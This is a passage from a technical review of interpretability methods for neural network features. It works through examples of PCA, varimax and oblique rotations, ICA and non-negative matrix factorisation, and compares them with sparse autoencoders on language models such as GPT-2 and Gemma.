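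Miller and colleagues chose a dictionary and trained Gemma to fit it, so this doesn't show that Gemma's own features were nearly orthogonal to begin with. Their method is useful for making a model easier to control, but anyone who used the resulting model to understand the original Gemma would be studying a different network. The finding that features don't tend towards orthogonality is also limited, because it concerns the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary, which may not be the features the original model used. The vision encoders, whose directions were only partly orthogonal, are better evidence about existing geometry because nobody had trained them for orthogonality.

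### Whether forced orthogonality distorts concepts

Kozlowski and colleagues object that making related concepts perpendicular may distort them. They cite a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations allow a network to generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns something about dogs by adding a multiple of the dog direction, ηf₁, to the weights of a readout. The readout's response to wolves, with direction f₂, then rises by η cos(f₁, f₂). The same overlap causes side effects in steering, but it is useful here because much of what is true of dogs is also true of wolves.

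This kind of generalisation is compatible with the result about colour and shape, because "dog" and "wolf" are two values of one concept, and Uselis and colleagues require perpendicular directions only between different concepts. Concepts such as kindness and beauty are more difficult because they are distinct but tend to go together in people's judgements. A model that represents them as perpendicular can more easily recognise something both cruel and beautiful, but it loses a reasonable way to guess whether something beautiful is kind.

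Kozlowski and colleagues report, as evidence of distortion, that whitening the token embeddings reduced their agreement with human ratings by about 20%. Before whitening, the cosines between scales had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations in people's ratings, which shows that the overlap carries information about how people use these words. But whitening is invertible, so the information is still in the embeddings, and only the way of measuring it has changed. People's ratings may also mix concepts. If someone rates "peace" as soft partly because peace is good, a direction that measures softness alone will agree less with that rating.

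The adapted Gemma models offer some evidence against serious distortion. The features that Miller and colleagues reported kept their meanings across all four penalties, and another language model could match descriptions of features to examples about equally well under each. However, their penalty squares each dot product, so one pair of directions with a cosine of 0.3 adds as much to the total as 225 pairs with a cosine of 0.02. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on large overlaps, which are also the most likely to reflect a real relationship. Swapping names, animals and places in maths problems would hardly reveal the loss of such relationships. Asking the adapted models to rate words on scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly would be a better test.

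## Principal components and their orthogonal and oblique rotations

Miller and colleagues trained a network until its features were nearly perpendicular. Principal component analysis (PCA) leaves a network unchanged and describes its activations with perpendicular directions, even if the features aren't perpendicular. It therefore can't return oblique features, but it can find the subspace they span. Factor rotation, which psychologists developed to interpret mental test results, then replaces the axes in that subspace with ones that are easier to interpret.

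### What PCA returns

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The variance along a unit vector p is pᵀΣp, and PCA first finds the p that makes this variance largest. At the maximum, Σp must be parallel to p, because otherwise turning p slightly towards Σp would increase the variance. So Σp = λp for some number λ, which makes p an eigenvector of Σ, and the variance along it is λ. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. This gives the other eigenvectors in order of decreasing λ.

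An input's score on component i is pᵢ·x. The covariance between the scores on two different components is pᵢᵀΣpⱼ = λⱼ(pᵢ·pⱼ) = 0. PCA therefore returns perpendicular directions with uncorrelated scores, and it can recover a network's features only if their directions are perpendicular and their activations are uncorrelated. The features must also differ in variance, because if two have the same variance, so does every direction in their plane, and PCA can't identify which directions are the features.

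A layer with five units and two features shows what happens when the directions are oblique:

f₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)/√3

f₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1)/√3

The features share the third unit. Their cosine is 1/3, so they are 70.5 degrees apart. Suppose their strengths z₁ and z₂ are independent and have variance 1. The covariance matrix is then f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. Multiplying it by f₁ + f₂ gives 4/3 times the same vector, and multiplying it by f₁ − f₂ gives 2/3 times that vector, so these two are the eigenvectors. Scaled to length 1, they are

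p₁ = (1, 1, 2, 1, 1)/√8, with variance 4/3

p₂ = (1, 1, 0, −1, −1)/2, with variance 2/3

PCA thus returns the sum and the difference of the features. The first component is 35.3 degrees from both features, and the second is further from both. The components are also misleading about which units are shared, since they have every unit in common except the third, which is the only unit the features share.

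### Rotating the components

The two components span the same plane as the features, so another pair of axes in that plane must line up with the features. One option is to rotate p₁ and p₂ together, which keeps them 90 degrees apart. The features are 70.5 degrees apart, so the best compromise is to place each axis 9.7 degrees outside its feature.

The other option is to multiply each component by the standard deviation of its scores before rotating. Factor analysts call the resulting weights loadings. In the example, they are

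(0.41, 0.41, 0.82, 0.41, 0.41) and (0.41, 0.41, 0, −0.41, −0.41)

Rotating by 45 degrees replaces these two vectors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This gives (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which are exactly f₁ and f₂.

| Description | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores | Angle from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0 | 0 | 35.3° and 54.7° |
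| Rotated at unit length | 0 | 1/3 | 9.7° |
| Rotated after scaling by variance | 1/3 | 0 | 0° |

Both rotations multiply by an orthogonal matrix. Rotating at unit length keeps the directions perpendicular but lets the scores become correlated, while rotating after scaling keeps the scores uncorrelated but lets the directions become oblique. Factor analysts normally rotate after scaling, so they call a rotation "orthogonal" when its factors are uncorrelated, even if its loading vectors aren't perpendicular. A researcher who reads that an orthogonal rotation fitted some activations well therefore can't conclude that the network's features have perpendicular directions.

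The covariance matrix doesn't reveal that 45 degrees is the right angle. If L is the matrix of loadings and R is any orthogonal matrix, then (LR)(LR)ᵀ = LLᵀ, so every rotation implies the same covariances. This is called rotational indeterminacy. Choosing a rotation takes an extra criterion, and the most popular is varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. For loadings λⱼₖ of n units on several factors, it maximises

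V = Σₖ [ (1/n) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ((1/n) Σⱼ λⱼₖ²)² ]

The term in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on factor k. It is large when the factor has large loadings on some units and near-zero loadings on the rest. In the example, V is 0.044 for the principal components and reaches its maximum of 0.053 at 45 degrees, so varimax recovers both features exactly.

That success depends partly on the two features being equally strong. If the strength of the first has a variance of 4 instead of 1, varimax misses the features by about 4 and 18 degrees. Kaiser suggested scaling each unit's row of loadings to length 1 before rotating, so that units with large loadings don't dominate. This reduces the errors to about 1 and 6 degrees.

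### When the codes are correlated

Now suppose that z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.5, as the strengths of two related features might. The covariance matrix of the activations becomes FΦFᵀ, where F has columns f₁ and f₂, and Φ is the factor correlation matrix, with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). PCA returns the same two directions as before, but their variances are now 2 and 1/3.

No orthogonal rotation can recover the features, because it always produces uncorrelated factors and the features' true strengths are correlated. With Kaiser's scaling, varimax again rotates by 45 degrees. It returns (0.56, 0.56, 0.71, 0.15, 0.15) and its mirror image. These directions are only 44 degrees apart, so part of the correlation between the codes has become extra overlap between the directions. Every unit also appears to be shared by both features. Without Kaiser's scaling, varimax leaves the principal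 components unchanged.

An oblique rotation allows the factors to be correlated. It multiplies the loadings by an invertible matrix T that need not be orthogonal, scaled so that every factor keeps a variance of 1:

Λ = LT, Φ = (TᵀT)⁻¹

The new description implies the same covariances as the old one, since ΛΦΛᵀ = LT(TᵀT)⁻¹TᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ. In the example, the matrix T with rows (0.577, 0.577) and (1, −1) gives Λ = F and a factor correlation of exactly 0.5. But infinitely many other choices of T fit just as well. Peeters (2026) states in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* that determining T for m factors requires at least m² − m restrictions, which is two for two factors and 9,900 for a hundred.

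Promax and oblimin are two standard ways to choose T. Promax starts from varimax and exaggerates its pattern:

1. Scale each unit's row of loadings to length 1 and apply varimax.
2. Build a target by raising every loading to a power, usually the fourth, while keeping its sign. In the example, this shrinks 0.97 to 0.87 but 0.26 to 0.004.
3. Use least squares to find the matrix T that brings the varimax loadings closest to the target.
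4. Rescale the columns of T so that each factor has a variance of 1, apply T to the loadings and undo the row scaling.

Some versions omit the row scaling. Without it, the third unit in the example would dominate the fit because it has the largest loadings, and promax would give a correlation of −0.04 instead of 0.5.

Oblimin has no intermediate target. It directly minimises

Σₖ<ₗ [ Σⱼ λⱼₖ²λⱼₗ² − (δ/n)(Σⱼ λⱼₖ²)(Σⱼ λⱼₗ²) ]

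The first term sums how much each pair of factors loads on the same units. The parameter δ controls how correlated the factors may become, and researchers often set it to zero, which leaves only the first term. The table shows the results for the example, with row scaling throughout and δ = 0.

| Method | Correlation between factors | Angle between directions | Error of each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
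| True features | 0.50 | 70.5° | – |
| Varimax | 0 | 44.4° | 13.1° |
| Promax | 0.59 | 77.4° | 3.4° |
| Oblimin | 0.53 | 73.0° | 1.3° |

Both oblique methods come much closer than varimax, but they make the directions too far apart and the codes too correlated. This happens because f₁ and f₂ share a unit, and the methods favour solutions in which factors share as little as possible. Oblimin can lower its criterion slightly by reducing both loadings on the third unit, though this introduces small negative loadings on units that a feature doesn't use. The error is small here, but a criterion that rewards unshared units is a poor measure of how much features overlap, and this bias could matter more in a network whose features share many units.

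Fixing the rotation still doesn't fully determine the codes. Factor analysis, unlike PCA, assumes that each observed variable has some noise of its own. Peeters points out that a model with m factors and n variables therefore has m + n unknowns for each observation but only n measurements, so different sets of factor scores can satisfy the model equally well. The problem disappears as the number of variables grows, so it should be less serious for a few factors in a layer with thousands of units than for a psychological test with twenty questions.

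### When a rotation recovers the true factors

Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the choice between rotations is a matter of taste only for Gaussian data. Other distributions contain information that the covariances leave out, so the choice can matter even if every rotation fits the covariances equally well. For most of a century, statisticians had objected that this equal fit made the choice arbitrary.

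In the example with independent strengths, dividing each principal component score by its standard deviation gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are the true strengths, turned by 45 degrees. If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian, a scatter plot of u₁ against u₂ is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so it doesn't show where the true axes are. If the features are sparse, most points lie near the centre, and the others form streaks along the axes of z₁ and z₂, because the two features are rarely active together. The psychologist Louis Thurstone recommended checking for such "radial streaks" before interpreting any factor, and the plots are still an easy test to run.

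Rohe and Zeng therefore apply varimax to the scaled scores instead of the loadings. The second term of V is then the same for every rotation, so maximising V means maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the scores. How that sum behaves depends on the kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for a distribution with heavier tails. For two independent factors with the same kurtosis, the expected sum at an angle θ from the true axes is

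2κ − 4(κ − 3) cos²θ sin²θ

When the kurtosis κ is above 3, the expected sum is largest at θ = 0, where the axes are correct. When κ = 3, it is the same at every angle. When κ is below 3, it is largest at 45 degrees, as far as possible from the correct axes. For example, a feature that is active on 10% of inputs, with a positive or negative strength of fixed size, has a kurtosis of 10, so the expected sum is 13 for the principal components and 20 for the true strengths.

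Their theorem covers any number of factors. It assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, that the factors are independent, and that each factor has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis above 3. Under these assumptions, the rotation that maximises the expected criterion is the true one, except that the order and signs of the factors may differ. A second theorem shows that the estimated strengths converge to the true ones for every input, even when the data matrix is noisy and mostly zeros.

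Neither theorem requires the feature directions to be perpendicular. Once the strengths are known, averaging zᵢx over all inputs gives the direction dᵢ, because the contributions of the other, uncorrelated features average to zero. The features also do not have to be equally strong, since scaling the scores removes such differences. This version of varimax is closely related to independent component analysis, the subject of the next section.

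If a neural network's features are sparse, they are likely to meet the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, whatever its distribution otherwise. A feature that is simply on or off meets the condition if it is on for less than about 21% of inputs. The independence condition is much harder to meet, because related features often occur together, as the months and Christmas words did in the Wikipedia experiment. The theorem doesn't cover such cases.

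The amount of data needed grows with the square of the number of factors. In a published reply, Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied the case in which the scores are an exact rotation of the true strengths, with no noise. For k factors with a fixed kurtosis above 3, varimax fails if the number of inputs is below some multiple of k², and succeeds if it is above a multiple of k² log² n, where n is the number of inputs. As the kurtosis approaches 3, a sufficient number is of the order of

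max{ k log n/(κ − 3)², k² log² n/(κ − 3) }

These results omit constants, so they give only a rough idea of scale. For 1,000 factors, k² is a million. Researchers can collect a million activation vectors from a language model, which produces one for every token of text, though vectors from neighbouring tokens are not independent.

Rohe and Zeng analysed 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of about 100,000 words each contained. Scatter plots of the eight leading principal components showed clear streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotation aligned the streaks with the axes. This is good evidence that the rotated axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that the factors were independent, because nobody knows the true topics of the articles.

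### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA looks for simple components from the start. One version finds the unit-length direction p that maximises pᵀΣp with at most s non-zero weights. Others replace this limit with a penalty on the size of the weights. In Rohe and Zeng's comparison, sparse PCA assumes that the directions of greatest variance themselves use few units, whereas rotation assumes only that some set of axes for the same subspace is sparse. In the five-unit example with independent strengths, only the second assumption holds.

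With a limit of three units, the first sparse component in that example is (0.5, 0.5, 0.71, 0, 0) or its mirror image, which does equally well. The first vector uses exactly the three units of f₁. But both features use the third unit, so that unit has the most variance and gets too much weight, which puts the component 9.7 degrees from f₁.

If the method requires the second component to be perpendicular to the first, the best choice is (0, 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which omits the shared unit and is 35.3 degrees from f₂. The scores of the two components also have a correlation of 0.38, so sparse PCA loses uncorrelated scores, one of PCA's two defining properties. If the method doesn't require perpendicular directions, the second component can be (0, 0, 0.71, 0.5, 0.5), which uses the same units as f₂.

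Requiring directions to be both sparse and perpendicular causes this problem. Two perpendicular directions can share units only if the terms of their dot product cancel, which is impossible when they share just one. They must therefore share either no units or at least two.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative as well rules out shared units. In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) required non-negative weights and perpendicular columns to divide a map of air pressure measurements into regions, with each location belonging to at most one. These constraints make sense for regions on a map, but applied to a network they would produce the partition view of neurons whether or not the network was organised that way.

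### Rotated word vectors

Before transformers became dominant, researchers tried rotating word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, trained two kinds of 300-dimensional vectors, skip-gram and GloVe, on the English Wikipedia. They applied four rotation criteria, each in an orthogonal and an oblique form. The criteria use two penalties, one for words that have large values on several dimensions and one for dimensions on which many words have large values. Quartimax uses only the first penalty, factor parsimony uses only the second, and varimax and parsimax combine them. Oblique quartimax is equivalent to oblimin with δ = 0.

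Park, Bak and Oh simplified each word's code, meaning its values on the dimensions, rather than the loadings of units. They rotated the vectors without first scaling them by variance. Their orthogonal rotation preserved perpendicular directions, although they describe it as assuming uncorrelated dimensions. Their oblique rotations allowed directions of length 1 at other angles. The comparison is unusually relevant to oblique features because it concerns the directions themselves.

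To measure interpretability, they took the five words with the highest values on each dimension and added an "intruder", a word with a low value on that dimension but a high value on another. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. It is high if the top words resemble one another and the intruder differs from them. They also measured how well cosines between word vectors matched people's judgements of similarity.

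| Vectors | Interpretability, skip-gram | Interpretability, GloVe | Word similarity, skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 1.258 | 1.095 | 0.374 |
| Varimax, orthogonal | 1.477 | 1.289 | 0.374 |
| Varimax, oblique | 1.398 | 1.222 | 0.422 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 1.596 | 1.261 | 0.374 |
| Parsimax, oblique | 1.386 | 1.174 | 0.421 |

Rotation made the dimensions easier to interpret. The top words on one of the original skip-gram dimensions were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic", while one rotated dimension had "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet". The orthogonal rotations scored higher on interpretability than the oblique ones for every criterion. The oblique rotations matched human similarity judgements better but did slightly worse on grammatical analogies.

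The interpretability score does not establish that the true features of word vectors are perpendicular. It uses cosine distances between words, which change under an oblique rotation but not under an orthogonal one, so the two kinds of rotation may not have been measured on the same scale. The score also measures only whether a dimension's top words belong together, and a dimension could score well even if it is some way from the direction that best represents its topic.

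Sparse codes with 3,000 directions, an early relative of sparse autoencoders, scored 1.089 for skip-gram, lower than the unrotated vectors. A larger dictionary was therefore not necessarily easier to interpret, at least by this measure.

PCA alone had smaller benefits. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. The models' individual coordinates had little in common, but their leading principal components matched well. Later components matched less reliably because their variances were nearly equal, and PCA cannot choose between directions of equal variance.

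Zobnin also proposed a measure of each dimension's interpretability, which is high when similar words have similar values on that dimension. He proved that the total over all dimensions is the same for every orthogonal rotation. PCA makes the first few dimensions score as high as possible, so the others score lower. This result is compatible with the gains that Park, Bak and Oh found, because Zobnin's total depends only on the products that define the covariances, which no rotation changes, while a list of top words depends on the extreme values, where sparse features stand out.

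### Oblique rotations on other data

A more recent comparison, which didn't use neural networks, favours oblique rotations. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, applied ten rotations to five standard datasets. Their index is the geometric mean of the share of variance that the factors explain and a measure of how concentrated each factor's loadings are. Rotation doesn't affect the share of variance explained, so differences in the index between rotations within a dataset reflect only how concentrated the loadings are. The last column of the table gives the typical size of the correlations between the promax factors, derived from a measure of orthogonality that they report.

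| Dataset | Varimax | Oblimin | Promax | Typical factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.511 | 0.592 | 0.601 | 0.61 |
| Psychological tests | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.488 | 0.48 |
| Breast cancer | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.34 |
| Wine | 0.488 | 0.504 | 0.520 | 0.26 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.477 | 0.490 | 0.496 | 0.24 |

Promax and oblimin scored higher than varimax on all five. Their advantage was largest for housing and smallest for the personality questionnaire, whose five factors psychologists generally consider nearly independent. We would expect this if oblique rotations help most when the underlying factors are correlated.

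But a higher score doesn't show that the oblique factors are the true ones. An oblique method can also produce any orthogonal solution, so the best oblique solution on any measure of simplicity is at least as simple as the best orthogonal one. This is how promax and oblimin produced factors simpler than the true ones in the five-unit example. Some of the oblique methods also gave different solutions from each other. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues used a second set of checks, based on Thurstone's rules for simple factors. On these checks, another rotation, geomin, did best or tied for best on four of the datasets, although promax had the higher index on all four.

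No published study appears to have applied promax or oblimin to a transformer's activations and tested whether the resulting features were faithful. A rotation also can't return more directions than the subspace has dimensions, so if a layer is in superposition, even a perfect criterion would have to leave out some features or merge them with others. A fair first test could use artificial activations with fewer features than dimensions, and vary the angles between directions separately from the correlations between codes.

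## Independent components and non-negative parts

Promax and oblimin choose a description by how few units its features share. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the codes, meaning the features' strengths, are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) assumes that a feature can add to the activations but never subtract from them. Both methods can return oblique directions, and researchers have recently compared versions of both with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models.

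### How ICA recovers oblique directions

A layer with two units can show how ICA works. Suppose its features are f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart, and their strengths are independent and each have variance 1.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation vector.
2. Whiten the data by dividing each principal component score by its standard deviation. The components here are (0.87, 0.5), with variance 1.5, and (−0.5, 0.87), with variance 0.5. In the whitened coordinates, f₁ becomes (0.71, −0.71) and f₂ becomes (0.71, 0.71), so they are perpendicular.
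3. Rotate the whitened axes until the scores along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. In the example, rotating by 45 degrees places one axis along each feature.

Let K be the whitening matrix and W the rotation. The rows of R = WK are the read directions, and the columns of its inverse, D, are the write directions. In the example, D contains f₁ and f₂ at their original 60-degree angle, because inverting K undoes the stretch that made them perpendicular. The rotation is orthogonal only in whitened coordinates, so it doesn't force the features to be perpendicular in the layer's original coordinates.

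The third step works because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables are, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed features. For example, if independent features each have a kurtosis of 10, an equal mixture of two has a kurtosis of 6.5, and an equal mixture of 100 has a kurtosis of 3.07, close to the Gaussian value of 3. FastICA, the usual algorithm, typically replaces kurtosis with the average of log cosh(s) over the scores s. For large scores, this function grows roughly in proportion to s rather than to its fourth power, as kurtosis does, so a few extreme inputs have less influence.

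Oblique directions from ICA are not by themselves evidence that the features are oblique. Every rotation in the third step gives the same covariances, and in the example the directions can be anywhere from 60 to 90 degrees apart. If the strengths were Gaussian, ICA would still return two directions, but the angle between them would be arbitrary.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions under which linear ICA recovers the sources, except for their order and scale. The data must be an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, of which at most one is Gaussian.

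This guarantee requires linearity. Without it, we can always construct independent components from two units by replacing the first unit's activation with its percentile, and the second's with its percentile among inputs that have the same first activation. These percentiles are independent whatever produced the data, but they need not resemble the true sources. The guarantee therefore applies to a network only if its activations are weighted sums of feature directions.

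The mixture must also be invertible, which rules out superposition. ICA looks for perpendicular axes in the whitened data, so it can't return more than n directions in n dimensions. Suppose the example has a third independent feature, f₃ = (−1/2, √3/2). The activations then have equal variance in every direction, so whitening changes no angles. No two of the three features are perpendicular, so at most one of ICA's two axes can match a feature. If each feature has a kurtosis of 10, every direction in the plane has a kurtosis of 6.5, so kurtosis can't identify even one feature.

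Like varimax, ICA turns correlation between codes into apparent overlap between directions. Two features may be perpendicular while their strengths have a correlation of 0.5. ICA must still return uncorrelated scores, so a solution that treats both features alike has directions 60 degrees apart.

### Axes that recur across languages

Word vectors provided early evidence that ICA's axes are not arbitrary. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional word vectors and named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. They found that a few axes were often enough to describe a word. For example, "ferrari" had large values on the axes for "cars" and "italian", and "kurosawa" on those for "film" and "japanese".

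They also ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, with 50,000 words from each, and then used translations to match the axes across languages. Matched ICA axes were strongly correlated and unmatched ones hardly at all, while principal components matched much less clearly. ICA axes also matched between ordinary word vectors and the transformer BERT, and across several image models.

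Yamagiwa and colleagues used the translations only after fitting ICA, so the agreement between languages can't come from fitting them together. This is good evidence that the axes are reproducible, but it doesn't establish that they are independent, because a direction can be far from Gaussian in every language and still be correlated with other features.

### ICA Lens

Despite these results, ICA had a poor reputation as a method for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used it as a baseline, and Barez and colleagues note that such early work found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that these comparisons underestimated ICA. The 2023 baseline used a standard FastICA program that was slow and often failed to converge on language model activations. They add that nobody had systematically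 tested ICA directions on such activations by having people label them or measuring how useful they were.

Liu and Han fitted ICA to every residual stream layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using activations from one million token positions per model. They changed the usual procedure in three ways:

- They divided each activation vector by its length before centring, because a few tokens have enormous activations that can dominate the fit.
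- FastICA normally stops only when every component has almost stopped moving between iterations. If this failed, they accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The table shows how the first two changes affected GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

| Activations | Rule for convergence | Layers accepted | Total iterations |
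|---|---|---|---|
| Original | every component | 2 | 3,492 |
| Original | 95% if the strict rule fails | 6 | 2,954 |
| Length 1 | every component | 8 | 3,107 |
| Length 1 | 95% if the strict rule fails | 10 | 2,741 |

With the original settings, FastICA failed on 10 of the 12 layers, which supports the claim that ICA's poor reputation was partly due to its implementation. But dividing by length also makes the features less independent. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 1. After division, the second has strength 0.32. If the first feature's original strength rises to 10, the second's strength after division falls to 0.10, even though its original strength is still 1. This may matter less than it seems, because the next transformer block normalises the residual stream in a similar way before using it.

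Scores along the ICA directions were much further from Gaussian than scores along random directions, which were nearly Gaussian. Scores along SAE directions were in between, even though SAE training doesn't directly reward non-Gaussian scores. Some of the gap between ICA and SAEs may arise because Liu and Han used read directions for ICA but write directions from the decoders for SAEs. When features are oblique, a dot product with a write direction also picks up other features, and this mixing makes the scores more Gaussian.

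ICA may also favour features that depend on a single word. Liu and Han measured how many tokens, ending with the current one, were needed to reproduce a component's response. Components that needed more context tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50. In GPT-2 Small, a component for the word "after" needed only one token and had an excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) of 298, while one for references to a spokesperson needed about five tokens and had an excess kurtosis of 24. Features that depend on broad context may therefore be harder for ICA to separate, because their statistical signal is weaker.

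### Whether people can interpret the components

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 components from each model, excluding any that had not converged. Annotators looked at the text that activated a component most, proposed a label and wrote new sentences to test it. For example, the component for "after" had a score of −22.7 at that word in "The puppy ran after the ball". When "through" replaced "after", the score was 1.5. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so a large negative score counts as a strong response.

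Annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to phrases, code, citations or broader topics such as immigration policy.

This is good evidence that people can interpret most stable ICA components. It doesn't show that ICA components are easier to interpret than SAE features, since the annotators didn't label a matching sample of those. The second expert also saw the original labels, which may have made agreement more likely.

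### ICA and SAEs on the same tests

To compare the methods, Liu and Han used two tests from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight measures originally designed for SAEs. One of these tests, sparse probing, measures whether a few features contain enough information to recognise a concept, such as whether a news article belongs to the category "World". The procedure is as follows:

1. Average each feature's strength over all tokens in an article.
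2. Rank the features by how much their average differs between "World" articles and others.
3. Train a linear classifier on the top k features and measure its accuracy on new articles.

ICA scores can be positive or negative, whereas SAE strengths can't be negative. Liu and Han therefore split every ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half, which the classifier could use separately.

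The results are averages over eight datasets and two layers of each model. ICA's accuracy was close to that of public SAEs with much larger dictionaries, and consistently higher than PCA's. ICA also outperformed another method that takes little compute, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, which builds a dictionary from activation vectors. ITDA adds a vector whenever the current dictionary can't reconstruct it well enough, and takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE.

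PCA and ICA can span the same space, so the difference between them must come from the axes they choose. Concepts seem to line up better with non-Gaussian directions than with directions of high variance. ICA's small dictionary doesn't seem to explain its performance. On one layer of Gemma, ICA did better than two small dictionaries taken from Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary is usable on its own.

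The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. They train a separate classifier for each category, set the N features most associated with one category to zero, rebuild the activations and measure how each classifier's accuracy changes. If removing ten features lowers the accuracy of the "World" classifier by 20 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 2 points on average, the score is the difference, 18 points.

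ICA scored higher than the public SAEs on all three models when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched or overtook it as N increased. Liu and Han (2026) explain on their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, that removing 500 features takes out a much larger share of ICA's small dictionary than of the SAEs' larger ones. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so ICA returns at most 1,536 half-components, and 500 is nearly a third of them.

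Dictionary size could also explain part of ICA's advantage when N is small. If an SAE divides a topic among many narrow features, removing ten of them leaves most of the topic in place. Liu and Han compared ICA with small SAE dictionaries only in sparse probing, so the perturbation results don't separate the effect of ICA's objective from that of having fewer features. They also warn that this test can be sensitive to its settings.

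### Overlap between ICA and SAE directions

ICA and SAEs seem to find partly the same structure. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. The table shows the lowest, median and highest of these values among the components that people had labelled.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
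| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

For comparison, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.08. The median match is far better than chance, but the matched directions are still about 65 degrees apart. The nearest SAE feature was active on the text that most activated the ICA component in the examples with median or high cosines, but not in those with low cosines.

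These results make ICA a useful first method that needs relatively little compute, but they don't show which set of directions is closer to the network's own features. Liu and Han recommend using ICA alongside SAEs rather than replacing them.

### How non-negative factorisation works

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) constrains the signs of the numbers instead of assuming they are independent. The activation vectors for many inputs form the columns of a matrix X, and their codes form the columns of a matrix Z. The goal is to find matrices D and Z, with no negative entries in either, that make DZ as close to X as possible. Semi-NMF requires only Z to be non-negative.

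| Method | Feature directions | Codes | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | any weights, linearly independent | uncorrelated, positive or negative | at most the number of units |
| NMF | no negative weights | no negative strengths | chosen in advance |
| Semi-NMF | any weights | no negative strengths | chosen in advance |

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the features g₁ = (1, 1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1, 1), which share the second neuron and are 60 degrees apart. If their strengths are independent and equally variable, PCA returns the sum and the difference of the features. NMF can't use the difference, (1, 0, −1), because it has a negative weight. NMF's features can't cancel parts of each other, so each tends to be a group of neurons that are active together. The groups can share neurons, because the second neuron's activation is the sum of the two strengths.

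NMF can recover g₁ and g₂ exactly if some inputs contain only g₁ and others contain only g₂. Any direction in their plane can be written as αg₁ + βg₂ = (α, α + β, β), so its weights are all non-negative only if α and β are too. Every permitted direction therefore lies between g₁ and g₂. An input that contains only g₁ is at the edge of this range, so NMF can reproduce it only if g₁ is one of the directions it learns. If every input contained some of both features, two directions less than 60 degrees apart could fit the data equally well.

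The requirement that each feature appear alone in some inputs is called separability. Unlike ICA, NMF doesn't require the features' strengths to be independent, but features that always occur together violate separability. NMF also can't be applied directly to data with negative values, and many transformer activations have them. Barez and colleagues add that NMF doesn't explicitly encourage sparsity and takes a lot of computation with large dictionaries.

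Semi-NMF can handle negative activations, but the guarantee in the example no longer holds. Let g₁′ = g₁ − 0.2g₂ = (1, 0.8, −0.2) and g₂′ = g₂ − 0.2g₁ = (−0.2, 0.8, 1). These directions are 82 degrees apart, yet they reproduce the data exactly with non-negative codes. For example, g₁ = 1.04g₁′ + 0.21g₂′. Semi-NMF therefore can't determine the angle between features without another constraint. Limiting the number of neurons in each feature would help here, because g₁ uses two neurons and g₁′ uses three.

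### Semi-NMF on language model neurons

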